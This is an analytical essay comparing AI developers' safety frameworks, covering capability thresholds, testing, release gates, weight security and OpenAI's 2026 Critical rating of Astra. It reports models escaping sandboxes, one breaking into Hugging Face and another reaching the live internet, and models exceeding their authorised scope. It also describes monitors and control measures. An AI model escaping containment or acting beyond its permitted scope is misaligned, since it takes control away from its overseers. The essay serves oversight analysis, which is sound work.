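OpenAI would rate a model Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could synthesise a known, regulated pathogen without human intervention. Anthropic's second threshold does not mention this case, and Anthropic would probably place the model over its first threshold only, since the weapon is not novel. A model that replaced the missing specialist for a team of recent PhDs would cross Anthropic's second threshold and probably reach OpenAI's Critical level too, although OpenAI does not define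 "expert".

The difference between the baseline dates matters less. OpenAI would count help that the best models of 2023 already gave as uplift and Anthropic would not, but current models are far beyond both baselines. It matters more that both dates are fixed. If a company compared each model with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model giving much uplift.

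### Automated AI research

The thresholds for AI research differ more because the companies are trying to describe something that has not happened yet. The Google DeepMind rows again use the wording of version 3.0, from before the company merged this category with misalignment.

| Threshold | What the model does | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
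| OpenAI, Critical | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, sustainably for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Human costs, within a factor of five; or the rate of progress without significant AI contributions |
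| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI | Approximately the same total cost |

Anthropic's second condition requires the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

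"Double" the rate of progress means two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company uses 3 times as much computing power to train its models and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Because the second year's gain multiplies the first, doubling the rate gives 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year, not 18.

Better research can improve algorithms faster than data centres can be built, so 81 is harder to reach if AI speeds up only the research. If computing power still grows by 3 times in the year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow by 27 times. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one, so algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double.

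This is one reason doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling progress. Suppose AI lets every researcher do twice as much work and, generously, that algorithms then improve twice as fast. Over the year, efficiency grows 9-fold and computing power 3-fold, for a total of 27-fold, far below 81. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers with twice as many ideas would compete for the same chips to test them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either kind of doubling. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not productivity.

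In July 2026 Anthropic said it would also not consider the threshold crossed if AI progress continued at 9 times a year but would have slowed to 3 times without AI tools. The tools would make an enormous difference, but Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing progress while AI keeps speeding it up, the trend may simply continue. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

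The exclusion makes sense if the only worry is runaway acceleration. But in this example AI would be doing much of the research, and people might understand less and less of it even though the overall pace had not changed. Anthropic's other condition could cover this case only once its models could replace the whole research staff.

OpenAI's High threshold is much lower than the Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds in the table. A model that gave every researcher at a company the equivalent of a skilled assistant, but did not accelerate the company's overall progress, would cross it but not the others. Anthropic once had a lower threshold too, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective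 assessments than it would like. Anthropic's current policy has only the higher threshold, though it concedes that earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible.

#### Five times or twice the speed

OpenAI's Critical level seems to come later than Anthropic's threshold. The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that a company could make roughly three years' worth of progress before OpenAI's rule took effect. That estimate is about right. If "several months" in OpenAI's rule means six, six months at five times the 2024 speed gives two and a half years of progress, not counting the period when research was still speeding up. On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, a year at five times the normal rate would mean an effective scaleup of about 59,000 times, compared with 81 times at double the rate.

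The two multiples differ slightly in meaning because OpenAI compares with progress in 2024, and Anthropic with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. OpenAI's Critical level can also be met by a superhuman research scientist, which could happen before any acceleration shows up. The critic dismisses this condition as too late to act on and notes that OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for recognising such a system. The second objection is stronger, because a condition meant as an early warning is of little use if nobody knows how to detect it.

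The critic also argues that a fivefold acceleration might be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the efficiency of algorithms for the first stage of training doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% range), a gain of about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

The same uncertainty is a bigger problem for Anthropic. With those figures and 3 times the computing power, a normal year could mean a 5-fold or 19-fold scaleup, and "double the rate of progress" could mean 29-fold or about 360-fold. Anthropic's lower multiple gives an earlier warning, but reaching it is also easier to miss or to detect by mistake.

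#### The latest ratings

Anthropic considered the risk from automated research very low in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic argued Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Those staff know the work better than any outsider, but the sample is small and they are judging their own employer's product.

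By August the evidence was weaker still. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a "low" rating that the company held with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the pace.

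Comparing how fast a company works with and without AI is informative, but Anthropic's threshold does not use that comparison. Under the threshold in place since July, a company could work twice as fast as it would without AI and still be below the threshold if its overall rate of progress had not doubled. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is for cybersecurity, and OpenAI rates self-improvement separately.

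### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers did not bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Its staff test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, staff should also consider what an attacker could achieve by training the model further.

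Small choices in elicitation can greatly change a result. One basic technique is best-of-N, in which testers take several attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. However, it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

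OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It starts with automated "scalable evaluations", each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The evaluations for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and include practical problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The scores alone do not settle the decision, because the group also considers how reliable the tests were.

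From October 2024, Anthropic required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so unclear evidence counted against the model. Version 3.4 of its framework is looser. A Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and the company could honestly answer no even if it couldn't rule out having crossed one.

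OpenAI took the more cautious approach with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this was a preliminary assessment, not a formal classification, and that OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025 when its models began to show advanced biology capabilities. OpenAI nevertheless paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

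OpenAI formally rated the model Critical on September 1, after more testing. It concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have treated a Critical model as an ordinary one for more than three weeks.

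Treating a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution makes sense when a false alarm would delay a product and inconvenience legitimate users, but a missed danger could contribute to thousands of deaths. The practice also means that the evidence a company requires before acting matters more than its written threshold. Two companies with identically worded thresholds could still act months apart if one responds when it can no longer rule out a capability and the other waits until it is convinced the model has it.

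If a threshold counts as crossed once a company cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a company with weak tests should reach that point sooner than one with good tests, because it knows less. In practice, it might instead take the absence of alarming results as reassurance. This precaution only works if staff treat a missing or saturated test as a reason for doubt.

### Self-judgement and fixed tests

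A company that defines its thresholds by describing capabilities writes the description, chooses the tests and decides whether the results are close enough. It also stands to lose money if it decides they are. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blogger worries about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and points out that the framework contains hardly anything about the evaluations, which are described in the reports OpenAI publishes with its models.

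*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also argues that outsiders are least involved in evaluating self-improvement, the risk OpenAI defines most vaguely. It reports that outside groups evaluated GPT-5.5 for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none evaluated it for self-improvement. It argues that OpenAI should instead set a numerical threshold, and halt when an independent body finds that its models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months.

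Developers reply that fixed tests go out of date. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations to be specified in advance, but the company dropped this requirement in 2024. It argued that such tests could miss emerging risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The saturated tests of 2026 support this argument. If Anthropic had set a passing score on one of them two years earlier, reaching that score would now be weak evidence that a model could replace a research team.

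The two-month rule might have the same problem. Someone would have to build a large set of realistic two-month tasks and time skilled people doing them, which is slow and expensive, and models might soon become too capable for the tasks to measure. But everyone would at least know in advance what result would trigger a halt.

OpenAI has moved partly towards numerical thresholds. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late November 2026, it proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of one. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, but acknowledges that interpreting shared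 standards will inevitably require some judgement.

Perplexity does not saturate as quickly as a test with a fixed set of answers. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Finally, a general measure can miss a specific danger, since a model that was good only at hacking might have an unremarkable perplexity.

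The developers are right that tests have to change, but this does not answer the complaint about who judges the results, because an outside body could update its tests as often as a company does. Anthropic accepts much of this complaint. It writes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

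Anthropic's own policy does not yet go that far. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model Anthropic has judged to be over the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. If Anthropic wrongly judged a model to be below the threshold, the model would not get the automatic review that might have caught the mistake.

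## What must be in place before a model is released or developed further

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to decide whether it may still release the model to the public, let its own staff use it, or continue training it. A framework can set conditions for each of these steps, and a company can block one while allowing the other two.

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. For example, a model that can break into well-defended computer systems might learn in training that the quickest way to pass a test is to attack the computer running it. Later, but still before release, an employee might give the model access to the company's source code. Criminals could misuse the model after a public release, but a rule that covers only release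 would not address the two earlier risks.

The table shows what four developers require before releasing a model or developing it further, and who decides. The Google DeepMind and Meta rows use versions 3.0 and 1.1 of their frameworks, which the companies have since replaced. xAI's two numerical limits, on restricted queries and dishonesty, apply to deployment.

| Developer | Public release | Internal deployment | Continued training | Who decides |
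|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release at High without sufficient safeguards | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use, at High in cybersecurity | Security controls at High; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | Named protections stay in place; published analysis of a significantly more capable model | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risks | No fixed bar, except in two scenarios that depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
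| Google DeepMind | An approved safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) | An approved safety case for large-scale use, at the AI research thresholds | Recommended levels of security | A corporate governance body |
| Meta | No release at high or critical | Access for a small group only | A stop at critical if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Company leaders from several disciplines |

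### Public release

OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This rule also covers some changes to a model already released, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently", so the rule's strictness depends on the people who apply it.

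Anthropic has no equivalent rule in version 3.4, but it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. These include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) at least as robust as its first generation, exemptions only for trusted users, a bug bounty programme and continual attempts by its own staff to break the safeguards. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

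Anthropic lists the stricter measures in a separate column of recommendations to the whole industry. One is that a developer whose model crosses the novel-weapons threshold should make a strong argument that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic uses these recommendations to plan its own work but says it cannot commit to them unilaterally.

If each company found that its new model was much more dangerous than the last, and that its existing filters no longer reduced the risk enough, OpenAI's rule would forbid release until the filters improved. Anthropic could release the model with the same filters without breaking a promise, provided its leaders explained in a Risk Report why the benefits justified the risk. It might well hold the model back anyway, since it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But it would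 decide that at the time, and nobody outside the company could predict the decision.

Anthropic's earlier policies listed specific controls for each level of danger. It moved to a looser format because it found such lists too rigid for capabilities that did not exist yet. That is a good reason to drop the lists, since an argument about risk, unlike a list, can be adapted to a new kind of attack. But Anthropic also dropped the rule that a model stays unreleased if the argument fails. The rigidity of lists does not explain that change, which Anthropic attributes to competition.

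Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company makes it generally available only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, Meta could not release a model rated high risk until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

### Internal deployment

The requirements for internal use are weaker. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, but its list of requirements does so only for models rated High in cybersecurity. (This requirement is at the centre of a later dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex.)

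For a model rated High in self-improvement, the same list requires only security controls. This is odd, because such a model does most of its work inside the company, where it could change the code that trains its successors. OpenAI's framework does cover internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier, so staff would have to test the model. But unless it was also rated High in cybersecurity, they would not necessarily have to show that it was aligned before many colleagues began using it.

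OpenAI partly addresses this gap in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. A model may receive approval for continued development and internal use if its residual risk is acceptable. But the document covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around the company's oversight.

Anthropic relies on disclosure for internal use, as it does for release. When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next Risk Report must then explain how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Internally, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. But the public analysis can arrive a month after the model has started work, and by then a misaligned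 model could have done a lot of damage to the company's code.

A compulsory delay could strengthen this gate. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. A legislature would set the period, starting at perhaps ten days and possibly rising to ninety. The developer could keep training during the wait; annawang considered blocking this too, but thought it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

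A fixed wait has the advantage that managers cannot shorten it when a rival announces a product, but it is crude. The proposal acknowledges that ten days might be plenty for a small improvement and far too few for a model whose problems appear only over long tasks or when hundreds of copies work together. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's sets a minimum testing period.

### Continued training

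OpenAI and Meta have the strongest wording on training. OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework said development should stop if a model posed a critical risk that the company could not mitigate in the planned deployment. Only a small number of experts would keep access to the model.

Before OpenAI can continue developing a Critical model, it has to set a standard for the safeguards and then meet it. The halt on its own, read literally, ends once the company has specified the safeguards, which it could do just by writing a document. But a more general rule elsewhere in the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from Critical models during development. The framework applies the same caution to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so the company should not wait for a formal rating.

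Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4 of its framework, it commits to delaying development in only two scenarios, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. For a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it plans several large projects instead. It will log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, including by employees. It will also test its models' tendencies systematically and fund unconventional security research. Anthropic can continue training during these projects.

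### Who can say no

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has a deciding role at every approval stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. Company leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts any residual risk and decides whether to deploy. The board can reverse the decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

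At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. Requiring both to approve could be a real check, but the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Risk Report promptly after the two approve it. They must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

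OpenAI's board has more explicit power over an ordinary release than Anthropic's does. More people at Anthropic have the information to object, because at least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report. Safety specialists cannot stop a release on their own at either company.

### Protecting the weights

These safeguards work only while the company controls the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Security therefore has to be in place during training.

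The companies describe their requirements in different terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Security at level 2 should stop most opportunistic professional hackers, and security at level 4 should stop most routine operations by the best state hacking agencies.

| Developer | Required or recommended protection | Attackers |
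|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Listed practices, such as layered defences, limited access and outside audits | External and internal, with no stated level of skill |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified in the framework | Not specified |
| Anthropic, own plan | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections | Excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry | Roughly RAND level 4 for novel weapons and automated research | The strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime |
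| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Recommended levels from RAND 2 for weapons to RAND 4 for automated AI research | Depends on the level |
| Meta 1.1, critical | Protection as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | Hackers and thieves, with no stated level |
| xAI, August 2025 | Security sufficient to prevent theft | A motivated non-state actor |

OpenAI's list contains measures that any well-run technology company should have, such as multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. An auditor can check whether these measures are in place. But a foreign intelligence service could still steal the model weights of a company that had all of them, and OpenAI does not say whether that would count as a failure.

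Anthropic narrowed its own standard in May 2025 by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers it had to stop. It reasoned that the relevant biological threat came from large numbers of amateurs, who were more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal a model. This makes sense for the non-novel threshold but less so for novel weapons, where the attacker is a well-resourced team that might find theft worthwhile. Anthropic seems to agree, since it recommends roughly level 4 for that threshold, but its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as the existing ones.

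### Astra, the first Critical model

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of these rules at OpenAI's highest level. The precautionary pause of August 7, 2026, covered any work on the model that did not meet OpenAI's new controls. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption and protection of the weights, and monitoring of every agent built on the model, even during training.

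Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

A second pause overlapped with this one. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This affected some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI then resumed smaller runs under stricter controls and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The Critical rule was therefore one of two causes of the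 delay, and OpenAI has not said how long the delay would have been with either cause alone.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework, which calls for a halt to further development, because some Astra training and evaluation continued through August. One defense is that the halt did not apply yet because OpenAI had not formally rated the model Critical. This is the weaker defense, since the framework also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The other is that OpenAI had specified the necessary controls by August 7 and only had to stop work that failed to meet them. That argument depends on treating a list in a blog post as the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI did not call it that.

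The list became more detailed on August 18. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and designed its networks so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet or other internal networks. It applied its strictest controls to all work involving Astra or cyber models. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because staff had not moved them to the new systems.

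OpenAI also set time limits for human intervention. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. A company would not want to spend this much computing power on monitoring every model, and version 2 of the framework did not specify when monitoring was required.

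By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence for a formal rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer running the browser.

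In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It identified two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and gave evidence on each. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

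These are large improvements, but they do not show how strong the safeguards for a Critical model must be. A refusal rate of 91.5% means about one request in twelve got through the model's own defences. OpenAI also has classifiers and account monitoring behind the model, so the overall protection is better. Still, the company chose the safeguards, ran the tests and decided that the results were sufficient, all within about a month. In April 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. If it had done so, readers could have compared Astra's results with a standard set beforehand.

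Writing the standard late has some merit. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident about weaknesses in its research systems that it might not have thought to cover a year earlier. But it could have written down the general requirements, such as how often a safeguard may fail, before it knew which model they would apply to.

### The same rating, two kinds of release

OpenAI restricted access to some of Astra's abilities. Under its September plan, the general version would refuse advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers would get the advanced abilities first, and more defenders would get them later through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

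GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on November 5, has the same Critical rating but almost the opposite safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits researchers set. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model completed 95% of tasks on one benchmark, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them.

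The main protection is therefore control over who uses the model. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers would have the model at first, because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that OpenAI restricts its high-risk tools to approved internet addresses and monitors the model continuously for misalignment.

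OpenAI's framework allows both approaches, since it requires that the remaining risk be low enough, not that the model refuse. But a model can exceed its instructions even when its customers are trusted. ETV Bharat reports that in tests of this problem without an extra safety prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided out-of-scope services 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The failure rate fell from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 1,400. That is reassuring for a single penetration test, but a customer who runs thousands would probably still see some failures.

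### Two models held back

GPT-6 Cyber and Astra reached at least some customers soon after their ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic have each also held a model back from general release, which raises the question of whether their frameworks required it.

OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its "safety standards". It does not attribute the decision to the Preparedness Framework, and the phrase could equally refer to the newer rules in its posts. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says more specifically that OpenAI held Astra back because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

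If that is right, the framework probably did require the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra is a successor to a Critical model, so it was presumably Critical too, and OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger from misalignment as well as misuse. That would be hard to show for a model that ignores its limits. This inference would fail if the other safeguards were strong enough to contain the model, in which case OpenAI might have held it back for reasons beyond the framework.

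In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, and the policy's change log doesn't record one being added or removed between version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, and version 3.4.

The other thresholds would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from general release either. If Mythos Preview crossed the threshold for misaligned models, Anthropic planned to describe the risk and its monitoring in a Risk Report. Anthropic must delay in only two scenarios, both limited to models over the automated-research threshold, and even in August the company did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research. The policy therefore allowed Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone with its usual protections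 against biological misuse, but the company decided not to.

This decision counts in Anthropic's favour, and it is a reason not to judge a company only by its framework. It also shows the weakness of relying on good judgement, because Anthropic could release the next model with similar abilities to the public without breaking its voluntary policy, and outsiders would have no written promise to cite. To release such a model, OpenAI would at least have to argue that its safeguards were sufficient.

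### Reviews at every stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) describes a process that covers all three gates more evenly than the company's framework does. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

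According to its November 18 account, OpenAI conducts safety reviews between three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company trusts a model least during research, when it runs offline in a sandbox inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one). OpenAI directs teams of its strongest models to continually try to escape or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

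OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company also tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. A review at the end of training would come too late if the model misbehaved partway through.

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training exploited a mistake in the network's configuration and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT Home reports. It has since built a control that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop order.

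The September response is better evidence that the new monitoring works than OpenAI's own replay of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had built the system with that incident in mind. In September the system caught a new incident, although only after the model had got out.

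In the internal stage, employees may connect a model to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. OpenAI can then no longer rely mainly on isolating the model, so it depends more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding software, and live monitoring. OpenAI describes the review before this stage as a general requirement, not just one for cyber models, so it fills the largest gap in the 2025 framework.

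The account is less definite about who conducts the reviews. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports for every deployment in scope and recommends what to do. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. If "may" means that some models can move from one stage to the next without the group seeing them, OpenAI has added an approval step before internal use but weakened oversight of the people who give the approval.

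## Safeguards reports and their counterparts

The quality of the review at each stage is limited by the documents the reviewers read. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works mainly from a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The Capabilities Report gives a model's results on the automated evaluations, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report describes the measures meant to keep a dangerous model from causing harm.

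### From a path to harm to a test result

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safeguards Report should include the ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, each matched to safeguards and security controls; details of how well the safeguards work; an assessment of the residual risk; and any notable limitations of the information.

OpenAI's safeguards report has to cover the different ways someone could misuse a model. A terrorist who wants help debugging a biological weapon might ask from an ordinary account, open new accounts if OpenAI bans him, or get hold of stolen weights and run the model himself. Training the model to refuse helps against the first approach and identity checks help against the second, but only security controls help against the third. For each safeguard, OpenAI's staff choose a way to measure it and a score it has to reach.

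The framework treats harm by a malicious user separately from harm by a misaligned model, and for each it lists the claims that could rule out a path to harm. The table gives examples of the safeguards and evidence that OpenAI suggests. Red-teamers are people who attack a system to test it.

| Source of harm | Claim | Possible safeguard | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help | Training the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks | How much effort red-teamers need to succeed |
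| Malicious user | Usage monitoring: OpenAI catches misuse before the harm is too great | Classifiers, human investigators and bans | Detection rates, response times, and time to patch a jailbreak |
| Malicious user | Trust-based access: the people with access will not misuse it | Identity checks and different limits for different customers | Abuse that OpenAI finds as it widens access in stages |
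| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | None, because the claim is about ability | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Misaligned model | Value alignment: the model avoids harm even without instructions | Training and steering against deception | Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and reports from past use |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment: the model follows instructions that rule out harm | Training on detailed rules of behaviour | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
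| Misaligned model | System oversight: people or other AI systems stop harmful actions | AI monitors, human approval and logs nobody can edit | How often monitors catch a deliberately hostile agent |
| Misaligned model | System architecture: the model has no means of doing the harm | Limits on internet access, credentials and memory | Attempts to bypass simpler versions of the controls |

At least one claim has to hold for each plausible path that OpenAI knows of, so one strong claim can be enough. But a single uncovered path can invalidate a report that covers all the others well. The case for GPT-6 Cyber depends heavily on trust-based access, because a model built to find security flaws cannot refuse to look for them.

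This happened with OpenAI's monitoring in July 2026. The company had concentrated on internal deployments and its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and later acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. The model that broke into Hugging Face was in a run where the monitors were switched off, so even perfect monitors would not have caught it. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

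OpenAI used to evaluate safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refuses an examiner's plain questions about pathogens gets a low score and so looks safe, but the score is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from the model after a week of looking for a jailbreak. Version 2 of the framework suggests measuring the attack itself, for instance by counting how many accounts a red-teamer can open without being detected.

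The evidence for security controls comes largely from audits and attempted break-ins. OpenAI aligns its controls with general standards such as ISO 27001, requires regular outside audits, and promises to publish summaries of key results.

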